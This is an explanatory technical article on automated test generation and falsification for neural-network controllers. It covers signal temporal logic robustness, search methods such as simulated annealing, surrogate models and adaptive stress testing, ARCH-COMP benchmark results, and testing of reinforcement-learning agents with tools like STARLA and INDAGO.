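# Automated test generation for neural-network controllers and human-in-the-loop verification

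## What is being tested, and what does a human do in the process?

A neural-network controller is a trained network that maps what a system senses to the action the system takes next. Engineers have trained such networks to steer cars, balance pendulums and advise aircraft on avoiding each other. Engineers can't tell how a network will behave by reading its weights, so they look for faults by running it. Faults often appear only after many steps, under conditions nobody thought to try, so engineers let programs choose many of the runs, which is called automated test generation. People still decide much of the process, beginning with what counts as a fault.

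### The closed loop

The physical or simulated system that the controller acts on is called the plant. A small example comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, whose 2026 benchmarks Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The plant is a ball on a massless rod, free to swing about its lower end. Its state has two numbers, the angle θ from upright (in radians) and the angular velocity θ′. With the benchmark's values for mass, length and gravity, and no friction, the equation of motion comes to

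θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where T is the torque that the controller applies. The sine term pulls the rod away from upright, so the controller has to push back. It is a network that learned by imitating recorded actions, and it picks a new torque every 0.05 seconds.

Suppose a run starts at θ = 1.1 with θ′ = 0.1, and the network outputs T = −0.6. The acceleration is then about −3.0, and one time step later the state is roughly θ = 1.105, θ′ = −0.05. That new state is the network's next input. The controller and plant form a closed loop, since each affects the other's next step. The sequence of states in one run is called a trajectory. The benchmark allows any starting angle from 1.0 to 1.175 and any starting velocity from 0 to 0.2, and requires the angle to stay between 0 and 1 from half a second to one second after the start.

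The output of −0.6 can't be judged good or bad on its own. If the network kept applying that torque, the rod would swing past upright in under 0.9 seconds and violate the requirement. If it applied no torque at all, the rod would fall the other way and also violate it. The result depends on which torques follow, and those depend on the states that earlier torques produced.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) noted in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns single calls to the network. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In its compressed form, 45 small networks issue one of five turn advisories every second. Researchers typically checked properties such as whether the network commands a turn when an intruding aircraft is straight ahead and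 approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) put the networks in a loop with a simple flight model. They made every assumption in the system's favour, including perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that only flies straight. Their method, which works backwards from collisions, still found near mid-air collisions, usually within a minute of computing. In one of them, the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving clear.

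Self-driving research provides a second kind of evidence. Developers often score a network on recorded drives, which continue as the human driver drove them, whatever the network outputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, gives the main structural reason why these open-loop scores differ from closed-loop scores: they grade the network only on the expert's states, not on the states its own actions lead to. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), the policy with the lowest error on recorded drives (0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394 for two others) was the one that failed when it had to drive in simulation.

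Open-loop scores sometimes track closed-loop performance more closely. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between one safety-aware open-loop score and closed-loop driving performance. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) reports that plain prediction error is even more weakly related to closed-loop performance than earlier studies had found. A well-designed open-loop score can therefore help rank controllers, but it cannot show that a controller is safe, because small deviations that are harmless over a few recorded seconds can grow over minutes of driving.

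### Testing, falsification and formal verification

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and judging each run. The test oracle is the formula, threshold or person used to judge the run. Judging a run doesn't always require knowing the right answer. In one method that Mazouni and colleagues review, the tester adds rain or snow to a camera image and checks only that the driving network's output stays the same. Passed tests are evidence about other runs only to the extent that those runs resemble the ones tested.

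Falsification is an automated search for a counterexample, a run that violates a stated requirement. The search needs a simulator and a precise requirement, but not the network's weights or equations for the system it controls. Engineers use it where proof is impractical. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) give the usual reasons in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*: the systems are complex, engineering practice is ad hoc, and for many practical cases no algorithm can decide whether the system meets the requirement. However, a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Random sampling is also a poor way to search. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, a batch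 of 1.5 million contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, or about one collision in 21 million runs.

Formal verification aims to prove that every trajectory from every allowed starting state meets the requirement, typically by enclosing all the states that the loop can reach. CORA, one of the tools in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, proved the requirement for the pendulum in about four seconds. Across 23 benchmark instances, CORA verified 14 (one of them only for a smaller set of starting states), falsified 7 and returned "unknown" for 2, meaning that the method could not determine whether the controller was safe. One of the unknowns was a spacecraft docking task in which the simulated runs looked stable but the computed enclosure grew too large to be useful.

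### Requirements as formulas

A program can search for a violation only if it can compute whether one has occurred. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals over time. Its smallest parts are comparisons such as 120 − speed ≥ 0, which operators such as "not", "and" and "until" modify or combine. The most used operators are "always between times a and b" and "eventually between times a and b".

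A formula of this kind is true or false of a trajectory. It also has a robustness, a number for the margin by which the trajectory meets the requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). The calculation goes from the inside of the formula outwards:

- for a comparison h ≥ 0, the robustness at a given moment is the value of h at that moment;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of the two robustness values;
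- "always" takes the lowest value in its time interval, and "eventually" the highest.

The pendulum's requirement is "always between 0.5 and 1 seconds, θ ≥ 0 and 1 − θ ≥ 0". A trajectory whose angle ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 during that time has robustness 0.1, because its smallest distance from either limit is 0.1.

The standard example in the field is a model of a car with an automatic transmission, which is useful here because it is simple. It contains no neural network, but robustness depends only on the trajectory, so it is calculated the same way when the controller is a network. The inputs are throttle (0 to 100) and brake (0 to 325), and the requirement is that speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. By the rules above, the requirement's robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in those 20 seconds.

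Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare two inputs without braking. They specify the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments over 50 seconds and connect the values with a smooth curve. The first input has full throttle at the first three moments and none at the other four, so the throttle is already closing when the 20-second window ends. Speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, and the robustness is about +0.4. The second input keeps full throttle throughout. Speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2, so the run is a counterexample.

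Robustness distinguishes the run that peaked at 119.6 from a run in which the car never moved, whereas a plain pass or fail would treat them the same. A search can therefore use robustness as its fitness function, the score for choosing which tests to try next, and look for tests that lower it.

The passing run's speed goes above 120 shortly after the 20 seconds are over, but the run still passes because the formula covers nothing after that point. The person who wrote the requirement has to decide whether the formula should cover later times.

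### Where people decide

A person may make decisions at seven points in the process: writing the requirement, setting the range of inputs, choosing the fitness function, directing the search, judging a failure, explaining it and repairing it.

The requirement defines what counts as a failure. For the aircraft, Bak and Tran used an existing definition of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. For the transmission, a person chose the values 120 and 20 seconds. The resulting formula is short enough to read almost like English, but people have trouble with longer ones.

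The range of inputs determines which failures testing can find. Testing misses failures if the range is too narrow and produces ones that no engineer will take seriously if it is too wide. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which covers the competition's falsification category, sets out the rules for the transmission. The rules allowed throttle and brake to act at the same time, which a careful driver would seldom do. Within the limits, teams could build their input signals in any "reasonable" way, which the participants agreed to judge by common sense. One tool tried only the throttle values 0, 50 and 100.

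Robustness is the default fitness function, but an engineer may know better which inputs are likely to make the system fail. The tool ATheNA therefore takes a weighted average of robustness and a score written by an engineer. For the speed requirement, the engineer's score rewarded high throttle during the first 17 seconds and little braking during the first 25, and it had a weight of 60 per cent. According to Khandait and colleagues, the engineers arrived at such scores by reverse-engineering each model, so they had done part of the search before the program began.

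Once a run of the search has started, the algorithm usually directs it, but a designer could look at the first results and aim the next tests at a particular group of states.

The verdict is usually the one step that a formula settles without human help, but there are exceptions. When the organisers checked the counterexamples that teams had submitted, their validation program rejected some inputs to an engine model because the throttle was at exactly 61.2 degrees, a value that the rules exclude. The true values were just below the limit, and exporting them to a file had rounded them up. It took a person to see that the program had judged the file correctly and that the team had also judged its own tests correctly.

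Explanation and repair come last, and Bak and Tran did both by hand. In one of their collisions, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the end, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, so the jump is a strong candidate for the cause. In another collision, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but it was already too late. They suggested either a longer range, which would probably mean retraining the networks, or a new advisory that forbids turning. They offered these as possible fixes and did not test them.

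### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to a person who is part of the system under test. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) test drones together with the people who fly them. They describe one of their own flights, in which a drone left its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The causes included a throttle stick that the pilot had left in the wrong position and a boundary for which nobody had set a response. To test whether the system can withstand such mistakes, their method uses a program to generate wrong or badly timed commands as test input, first with simulated operators, then with real people at a simulator, and finally in the field.

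"Human in the loop" can also mean that a person takes part in the checking process and makes some of the decisions between or during the automated steps. This is human-in-the-loop verification, the sense used from here on. The person helps find where the controller fails, though the controller itself may run without a human operator.

The person's involvement in this process varies. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers on human involvement in fuzz testing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random or altered inputs to make it fail. It distinguishes monitoring, where people watch the search and interpret its state, from steering, where people change its course while it runs. Most current tools support neither and use the expert only to set up the run and read the reports at the end. The review covers software in general, where a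 single test is often quick. Simulating a plant can take far longer, and some industrial models need hours for one run. A badly chosen test then wastes more time, but the longer runs also give a person time to think about the next test.

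## How does a program search for a violation of a written requirement?

Robustness turns the search for a counterexample into a minimisation problem. The starting state x₀ and the input signal u (the throttle position over time, for example) determine a run, and the formula gives that run a robustness ρ. The program then looks for

min ρ(x₀, u) over all allowed x₀ and u.

It does not have to find the true minimum and can stop at the first run with ρ below zero.

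The pendulum benchmark has only two unknowns, the starting angle and the starting velocity. Most benchmarks also have an input signal, which can take a different value at every moment. There are far too many possible signals to search by trial and error, so most tools simplify the signal first.

### From a signal to a list of numbers

S-TaLiRo, a falsification toolbox from 2011, and its Python version, Ψ-TaLiRo, describe a signal by its values at a few control points and interpolate between them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues explain that the car example uses seven throttle values and three brake values, so the program searches a ten-dimensional box.

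One of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks with a neural controller is a magnet that floats above a coil. The input is a reference position between 1 and 3, and a network controls the current that moves the magnet there. Whenever the magnet is more than 0.005 + 0.03 × reference from the reference position, it must come back inside that distance within two seconds and then stay there for a second. In the competition's flexible input format, teams choose their own control points, but the reference can jump at most once every three seconds. In the fixed format, the reference has three constant segments over 40 seconds, so an input is three numbers.

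The format can determine whether a search succeeds. Another requirement is that, in its first three seconds, the magnet must rise above 3.2 and then settle near 2. Khandait and colleagues report that random sampling, limited to 1,500 simulations per attempt, found a violation in none of ten attempts with the flexible format and in eight of ten with the fixed format.

### Why robustness is hard to minimise

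Robustness takes the lowest or highest value over a period of time, so a single moment usually determines it. In the car example, that moment is the end of the 20-second window, when the speed peaks. The last two throttle values, at about 42 and 50 seconds, have no effect on robustness, so varying them doesn't help the search find the direction of a violation.

The minimum and maximum also create sudden changes in the robustness's slope. Suppose the pendulum's angle ranges from 0.12 to 0.90 in the half-second that counts. The upper limit of 1 is closer, so the robustness is 0.10. Shifting the whole trajectory down by 0.01 raises the robustness to 0.11. Shifting it down further lowers the robustness again, because the lower limit of 0 is now closer. There are violations on both sides of this peak, but a search that only accepts steps that lower the robustness can reach those on just one side.

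Another problem arises when a requirement combines quantities with different units. For example, a car might have to stay below a speed of 120 and below 4,750 engine revolutions per minute. If a run peaks at 100 and 4,600, the margins are 20 and 150. The robustness is the smaller margin, 20, which does not reflect the engine speed at all, even though the engine speed is proportionally much closer to its limit. Researchers call this the scale problem. The tool ForeSee addresses it by minimising the robustness of one part of the formula at a time, using a tree search to decide which parts to try more often.

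### Propose, simulate, score, accept or reject

Simulated annealing is a common way to search such a landscape, and one of the methods in S-TaLiRo. It treats the system as a black box, which means that the program observes only inputs and outputs. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, set out the procedure as follows:

1. Pick a random input, simulate it and compute its robustness. Stop if the result is negative.
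2. Change the input slightly at random, simulate the new input and compute its robustness. Stop if the result is negative.
3. If the new robustness is lower than the old one, continue from the new input. If it is higher by an amount Δ, continue from the new input with probability e^(−Δ/T), and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Lower T, the "temperature", and go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, start again from a new random input, until the budget runs out.

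The search can cross a ridge of higher robustness because it sometimes accepts a worse input. At T = 0.1, the program accepts an input whose robustness is 0.1 higher about 37 per cent of the time. At T = 0.02, it does so less than 1 per cent of the time. The search therefore moves fairly freely at first and, as T falls, moves almost only towards lower robustness.

Black-box search has had mixed results on neural controllers. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, a 2021 benchmark study, gave four existing falsification algorithms 30 attempts at each problem. They failed on several of the systems with AI controllers, and no algorithm was best on every problem. But a failed search is hard to interpret, because the controller may have met its requirement.

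### What the inside of the loop adds

A black-box search gets one number from each simulation. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) describes a program that also gets a search direction. The program needs linearisations of the closed loop, but not the plant's equations or the network's architecture. These linearisations are matrices A and B that give the effect of a small change in the state or the input on the state's rate of change. Simulink, modelling software widely used in industry, can compute them for the network and the plant together.

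The method comes from optimal control and works backwards from the moment that matters:

1. Simulate the current input. Find the critical time t\*, when the trajectory x comes closest to violating the requirement, and the critical point z\*, the nearest state at which it would do so. In the car example, t\* is 20 seconds and z\* is a speed of 120.
2. Set λ(t\*) = x(t\*) − z\*, the gap that the search has to close.
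3. Compute λ at all earlier times by solving λ′ = −Aᵀλ backwards from t\*. The result shows how strongly a small change in the state at each moment would affect the gap.
4. Change the starting state by −hλ(0) and the input at every moment by −hBᵀλ(t), where h is a small step size. Cut off anything outside the allowed range and simulate again.

In a made-up system with one state, let A = −1, so that disturbances die away, and let B = 1, t\* = 2 and the gap be 0.2. Then λ is 0.2 at the critical time but about 0.027 at the start. The method therefore changes the last moments of the input about seven times as much as the first, because the effect of an early change has mostly faded by t\*. It adjusts the whole signal in one backward pass and needs no control points.

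The main test was a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, which has an internal memory. The steam flow could vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. From three different starting signals, the backward method alone lowered the robustness from around 0.2 to about 0.0003, but never below zero, so it found no violation. Yaghoubi and Fainekos then combined it with S-TaLiRo's global searches, switching to the backward method whenever the global search had gone a set number of samples without improvement. Each version had 50 attempts of up to 60 seconds. Random sampling and simulated annealing alone found no violation, after about 600 simulations per attempt. With the backward method added, both found one in all 50 attempts, after an average of 87 simulations for random sampling and 62 for simulated annealing.

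The difference is striking but comes from one system. The violations were also tiny, with the pressure leaving its permitted band, which is 0.5 wide, by less than 0.002 on average. Whoever chose the limits would have to judge whether that matters. The method also requires the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input, to be smooth, as tanh is. It does not cover networks built from ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero.

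Other researchers have used neuron activity to guide the search. The 2021 abstract *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems* proposes recording whether a neuron becomes active at some moment, whether it stays active for a given duration, and how its activity changes over time. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *FalsifAI*, built a search with two loops on this idea. The outer loop looks for input signals that produce patterns of neuron activity not yet seen in testing, and the inner loop starts from those signals and lowers the robustness. The outer loop keeps the search from using all its time near one local minimum of robustness.

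In preliminary experiments on an adaptive cruise control system, adding coverage raised the share of attempts that found a violation. Testers use coverage on the assumption that exercising more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to appear. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Coverage may still help to spread out a search, whether or not higher coverage indicates a safer system.

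### Looking for likely failures

Engineers usually care more about a failure that could plausibly happen than one that requires a long series of coincidences, so adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Here, the program controls the environment of the system being tested and chooses actions to make the system fail.

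Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. Once a second, a camera on the right wing took a picture. Software reduced the picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a small network turned it into a rudder command. A failure meant drifting more than 10 metres from the centreline within 200 metres of taxiing. In 400 earlier random simulations under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

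The stress test could disturb each picture. For every step before a failure, the learner's reward was the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A run that ended without a failure received a large penalty, which grew with the distance from failure. The learner therefore had to find a failure first and could then make it more probable.

Searching was difficult because each picture has 128 pixels, and the number of possible disturbances grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Julian and colleagues got around this with Marabou, a tool that verifies properties of a single call to a network. Given a picture, Marabou can determine whether changing each pixel by at most δ could shift the rudder command by at least ε, and if so, it supplies an example. The program repeated this query with different values of ε, ten at a time, to find the disturbance of size δ that shifts the command furthest.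 The learner then had to choose only one number per step, whose magnitude set the size of the disturbance and whose sign set the direction of the push. The assumed probability of a disturbance also depended only on δ, with small disturbances more likely than large ones.

With two options per step, pushing the command up or down at full strength, the search found no failure for δ up to 0.027 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), but it found one at 0.028. At 0.040, pushing the same way at every step drove the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.035, a constant push was not enough, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, taking it over the edge in 21 steps. For comparison, Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random disturbances at each step, which took about the same time. With these disturbances, the aircraft never strayed more than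 5 metres.

The score used to rank failures by likelihood adds a negative number for every step, so shorter failures tend to score higher. Eleven disturbances of 0.040 scored −98, while 26 weaker ones of 0.028 scored −126. The search does not always find the most likely failure. With six options per step, including the two original ones, it returned a failure scoring −250, although the 21-step failure scoring −148 was still available. The probability model also favours Marabou, because it treats a carefully constructed pattern as no less likely than random noise of the same size. The weak results with random disturbances suggest that such patterns are rare.

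The search produced a list of disturbances but did not explain why they worked, so Julian and colleagues had to work that out themselves. They reconstructed full-size pictures from the disturbed ones and saw that the lines along the taxiway's edge had become darker and hard to make out. They also noticed that the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the same size of disturbance shifted the rudder command much more. They hypothesised that the network was easier to mislead between dashes, and tested this by repeating the attack from different positions along the taxiway. Only the runs that crossed between dashes reached the edge. An engineer can act on this finding in a way that is not possible with the 21 altered pictures alone.

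### Searching a cheaper copy

All these searches need many simulations, and some simulations are slow. A surrogate model is a fast, learned approximation of the simulator. The tool ARIsTEO, for example, runs the real model once, fits a simple surrogate to the result and searches the surrogate for a violation. It then tries the violating input on the real model. If the real model also violates the requirement, the search ends. If not, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the surrogate and searches again.

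A surrogate can also replace only the controller. Shi and colleagues' tool Synthify does this because neural controllers can take 4 to 50 times as long to run as simple linear ones. Synthify builds a short program of one or a few linear controllers that imitates the network, then searches for violations with that program in place of the network. When a requirement has several parts, such as keeping a car's heading within 90 degrees and its distance from the centreline below 2 metres, Synthify works on one part at a time. It usually picks the most promising part but occasionally picks one at random, so that an easily violated part does not take up the whole search.

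On eight systems whose controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, Synthify's success rate was on average 83.5 per cent higher than Ψ-TaLiRo's for the same number of trials. Synthify also found a single violation 12.8 times faster. These figures combine the effects of using a controller that takes less compute to run and of the new way of choosing parts of the requirement.

A program can calculate a violating input directly if it has a good enough surrogate. FReaK, a tool from 2024, learns a model that is linear in a larger set of quantities computed from the state, and a solver then finds the input with the lowest robustness. In the 2025 competition, FReaK had the best result on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare.

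Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, avoid the linear form. Their tool, FalConN, first trains a neural differential equation, in which a small network gives the rate of change of the state. Symbolic regression then searches for a formula that behaves like the network, built from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines. It selects the formula that best reproduces whole trajectories, since small errors in the rate of change can add up over a run. An optimiser uses the formula's exact derivatives to find the input with the lowest robustness, and FalConN tries that input on the real system. If the input doesn't violate the requirement, FalConN adds the run to its data and retrains from scratch.

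The optimiser needs a smooth function, so FalConN replaces each minimum with

min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ −(1/k) log(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₘ)),

and treats maximums in a similar way. The approximation improves as k grows, but a large k also makes the function harder to optimise. Kötz and colleagues set k to 2. At that value, the smoothed minimum of 0.1 and 0.2 is about −0.2, which would count as a violation although both margins are positive. The check on the real system is therefore essential, even when the learned formula is accurate.

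Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on the magnet and allowed only ten runs of the real system per attempt. FalConN found a violation of the settling requirement in all ten attempts, after an average of three runs. When they widened the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.04 times the reference, which makes violations harder to find, it again succeeded in all ten, after an average of 2.4 runs. For the requirement on the first three seconds, it succeeded in six of ten attempts.

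The comparison with the competition's tools is not quite fair, however. FalConN could change the reference freely at every time step, and the steps for the settling requirement were 0.2 seconds long. The competition allows a jump only every three seconds in one format and only three constant segments in the other. Kötz and colleagues note that their counterexamples change the reference too rapidly for the magnet to settle. Even a very good controller would fail under those conditions. The low number of runs is impressive, but it is probably due in part to the easier problem.

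### Results on the neural benchmarks

The ARCH-COMP falsification category is the closest thing the field has to a common test. Teams run their own tools ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. Eight tools took part in 2026.

Only two of the eight benchmark groups, the magnet and the steam condenser from the 2018 study, contain a neural controller. Five others have none: the car transmission, the engine's fuel control, the chasing cars, the F-16's ground avoidance and the pacemaker. The last group consists of five synthetic models trained on input and output data, but none of them has a network controlling a plant.

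The table shows how many attempts out of ten found a violation, with the average number of simulations for the successful attempts in brackets. The competition results are for the flexible format. ConBO-LS is a method in Ψ-TaLiRo that fits a statistical model to the robustness values and samples where low values seem likely. It must share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a benchmark.

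| Requirement | Random sampling | ForeSee (2026) | ConBO-LS (2025) | FReaK (2025) | FalConN (own input rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet settles, tolerance 0.03 | 10 (39) | 10 (73) | 10 (367) | 10 (2) | 10 (3) |
| Magnet settles, tolerance 0.04 | 0 | 9 (326) | 0 | 10 (31) | 10 (2.4) |
| Magnet's first three seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (192) | 6 (4.8) |
| Condenser pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (45) | not tested |

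On the easiest requirement, random sampling needed fewer simulations than two of the more elaborate methods. It failed on the other three requirements, where the methods that learn a model of the system's dynamics did best. This fits the 2018 result, since both approaches provide the search with information about how an input affects the state over time.

FReaK did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools that reported a result for the condenser that year found a violation. Two earlier methods had found one in every attempt, so the 2026 results alone could wrongly suggest that the condenser is safe. There was progress on the magnet with the fixed input format. GLLMPro, a new tool that uses a language model to propose inputs, violated the 0.04 requirement in all ten attempts, after 170 simulations on average. ForeSee succeeded in five attempts and ConBO-LS in none.

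Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner because no tool was consistently better than the others and several had results for only some of the benchmarks. Overall rankings are an especially poor guide for testing a neural controller. LLM-Falsifier, which also relies on a language model, beat the 2025 tools on 14 of 21 requirements. But on three of the four requirements in the table, it found only one violation in 30 attempts, with at most 100 simulations per attempt.

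## How are controllers trained by reinforcement learning tested?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller's network to increase the total of the rewards the controller receives after each step. The controller has no expert actions to imitate. Researchers usually call such a controller an agent and one complete run an episode. A test is normally a starting situation, such as the position of a car or the shape of a track, and the verdict is based on the whole episode.

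### Reward is an unreliable guide to failure

A search for failures can use total reward as its fitness function and look for episodes where it is low, but it may miss unsafe ones. For example, a driverless car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and earn more reward. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes reward faults, where the total reward is too low, from functional faults, where the system enters an unsafe state.

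In the Cart-Pole benchmark, a controller can also earn a high reward in an episode that ends in a fault. The controller moves a cart left and right to balance a pole, and earns one point for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. If the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, the episode ends and counts as a functional fault, but the controller loses no points. A cart that crosses that limit at step 190 still earns about 190 points, well above the controller's average of 124.

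Reward can also be a poor guide to how close a passing test came to failing. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) used a version of Cart-Pole in which every passing test earns exactly 500 points, so reward can't distinguish a narrow pass from an easy one. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad, some starting states that were nowhere near the failures earned low rewards, which could send a search to the wrong place. Reward was a good guide in Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley, because low-reward passes surrounded the failures.

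Training also produces a log of which situations the controller failed, out of the thousands of random ones it practised on. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used a parking benchmark in which training took 8,789 episodes. They discarded the first 30 per cent, because an untrained controller acts at random and fails almost everywhere, which left 206 failures.

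### STARLA searches over whole episodes

Zolfagharian and colleagues' tool, STARLA, uses a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates in a population. Each candidate is an entire episode, written as a list of states and actions.

Exact states rarely repeat, so STARLA first groups similar ones into abstract states. The network under test estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same abstract state if

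⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action a,

where the brackets mean rounding up and d sets how coarse the groups are. With d = 1, a state with values of 12.3 for "left" and 11.8 for "right" is in the same group as one with 12.9 and 11.2, because both pairs round up to 13 and 12. The groups therefore depend on the network's estimates, not directly on where the cart is.

On Cart-Pole, this reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035. STARLA then describes each episode by which abstract states occur in it, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) learns to predict whether the episode contains a fault. It was right for 97 per cent of the episodes held back for testing. Accuracy was only 63 per cent with very fine groups (d = 0.005) and 77 per cent with just four groups (d = 100), so d needs tuning for each system. In the team's version of Mountain Car, where crossing the left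 border is a fault, accuracy was 99 per cent.

The search then works as follows:

1. Start with a population of random runs (1,500 for Cart-Pole).
2. Give each episode three scores: its total reward, its predicted probability of being free of faults, and the average gap in probability between the chosen action and the next most likely one. Lower is better for all three. A small gap means that a slight disturbance could change the action.
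3. Cut an episode at a random state, find another episode that contains the same abstract state, and swap their endings.
4. Occasionally change one state slightly, such as the angle of the pole, and run the controller from there.
5. Keep the episodes that do best on each score, and repeat for up to ten generations.
6. Run the final episodes in the simulator and keep those that the controller can reproduce and that do fail.

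Mazouni and colleagues describe the usual genetic search, in which the program runs every candidate to score it. STARLA runs fewer simulations because it doesn't run spliced episodes until the search ends. The two halves of a spliced episode may not fit together, because the states where they join match in estimated reward but not necessarily in position or speed. If, during the final check, the controller chooses a different action from the one in the episode, STARLA replaces the state the controller observes with the one from the episode. It rejects the episode only if the action still differs.

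Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this substitution on the grounds that real sensors are imprecise, and report that 94 per cent of the mismatched states on Cart-Pole were within a cosine distance of 0.25. That is a loose standard, because a distance of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees between the two lists of numbers, and the measure ignores how large the numbers are. Some of the faults may therefore depend on the substitution.

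With a budget of 5,441 runs on Cart-Pole, STARLA found 2,367 faulty episodes on average, compared with 1,789 for random testing. On Mountain Car, it found 466, compared with 390. These budgets exclude the initial random runs, but STARLA still found more when the team included them. However, faults were easy to find in these controllers, and about a third of the random Cart-Pole runs contained one. We can't tell from these results how well STARLA would do on a controller that fails once in a thousand runs.

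### Can an engineer read STARLA's rules?

After the search, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate faulty episodes from passing ones. Each path through a tree is a rule. On Cart-Pole, the median precision (the share of flagged episodes that were faulty) was 98.75 per cent, and the median recall (the share of faulty episodes that the trees flagged) was 98.90 per cent. On Mountain Car, the medians were 96.25 and 93 per cent. The faulty episodes came from STARLA and the passing ones from random runs, so some of the trees' accuracy may come from differences between spliced and ordinary episodes.

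The rules list only abstract states that must be present or absent. One Cart-Pole rule classifies an episode as faulty if it contains abstract states 12 and 23 but not 5. An engineer can't use this rule as it stands, because the numbers are labels for ranges of estimated reward.

To translate the rule, the team collected the original states in each group and looked at their typical position, velocity, angle and angular velocity. In states 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right border and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the controller has to push the cart over the border to catch the pole. In state 5, the pole leans less and the cart still has enough track to recover.

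An engineer could use that description, for example, as a warning while the system runs. But people wrote it after studying the distributions behind the rule. This worked because a Cart-Pole state consists of four numbers with a physical meaning, and it would be much harder with camera images. The rule also leaves out the order of the states and describes a moment shortly before the failure, so it doesn't identify the starting situations that lead there. Zolfagharian and colleagues left the question of whether engineers can use such rules for future work.

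### INDAGO predicts failures from the training log

Biagiola and Tonella's tool, INDAGO, searches over starting configurations instead of episodes. In the parking benchmark, a configuration is 24 numbers that describe the target space, the car's heading and position, and which of the 20 spaces are occupied. A small network learns from the controller's training log to predict whether a configuration leads to failure. This surrogate model replaces the simulator during the search. INDAGO changes the numbers that most affect the prediction, then simulates only the configuration with the highest predicted chance of failure.

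The predictor was poor. Only 24 per cent of the parking configurations it flagged were failures, and it caught 17 per cent of all failures. The figures were better on Humanoid, where a two-legged robot starts in a slightly disturbed posture and must not fall, at 62 and 48 per cent. On Driving, where a car follows a generated track by camera, they were 25 and 12 per cent. A search can still use such a predictor because it needs only a rough direction, and a wrong prediction wastes just one simulation.

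Out of 100 tests, random generation found about one failure on each benchmark. INDAGO's hill climbing, which improves one configuration step by step, found 13 on Parking, 3 on Humanoid and 11 on Driving when it started from recorded failures. Its genetic search found 27, 4 and 42. However, most of the 42 Driving failures involved similar behaviour. They scored 13 per cent for diversity, where 100 per cent means an even spread over the different kinds of behaviour, while hill climbing's 11 failures scored 87 per cent.

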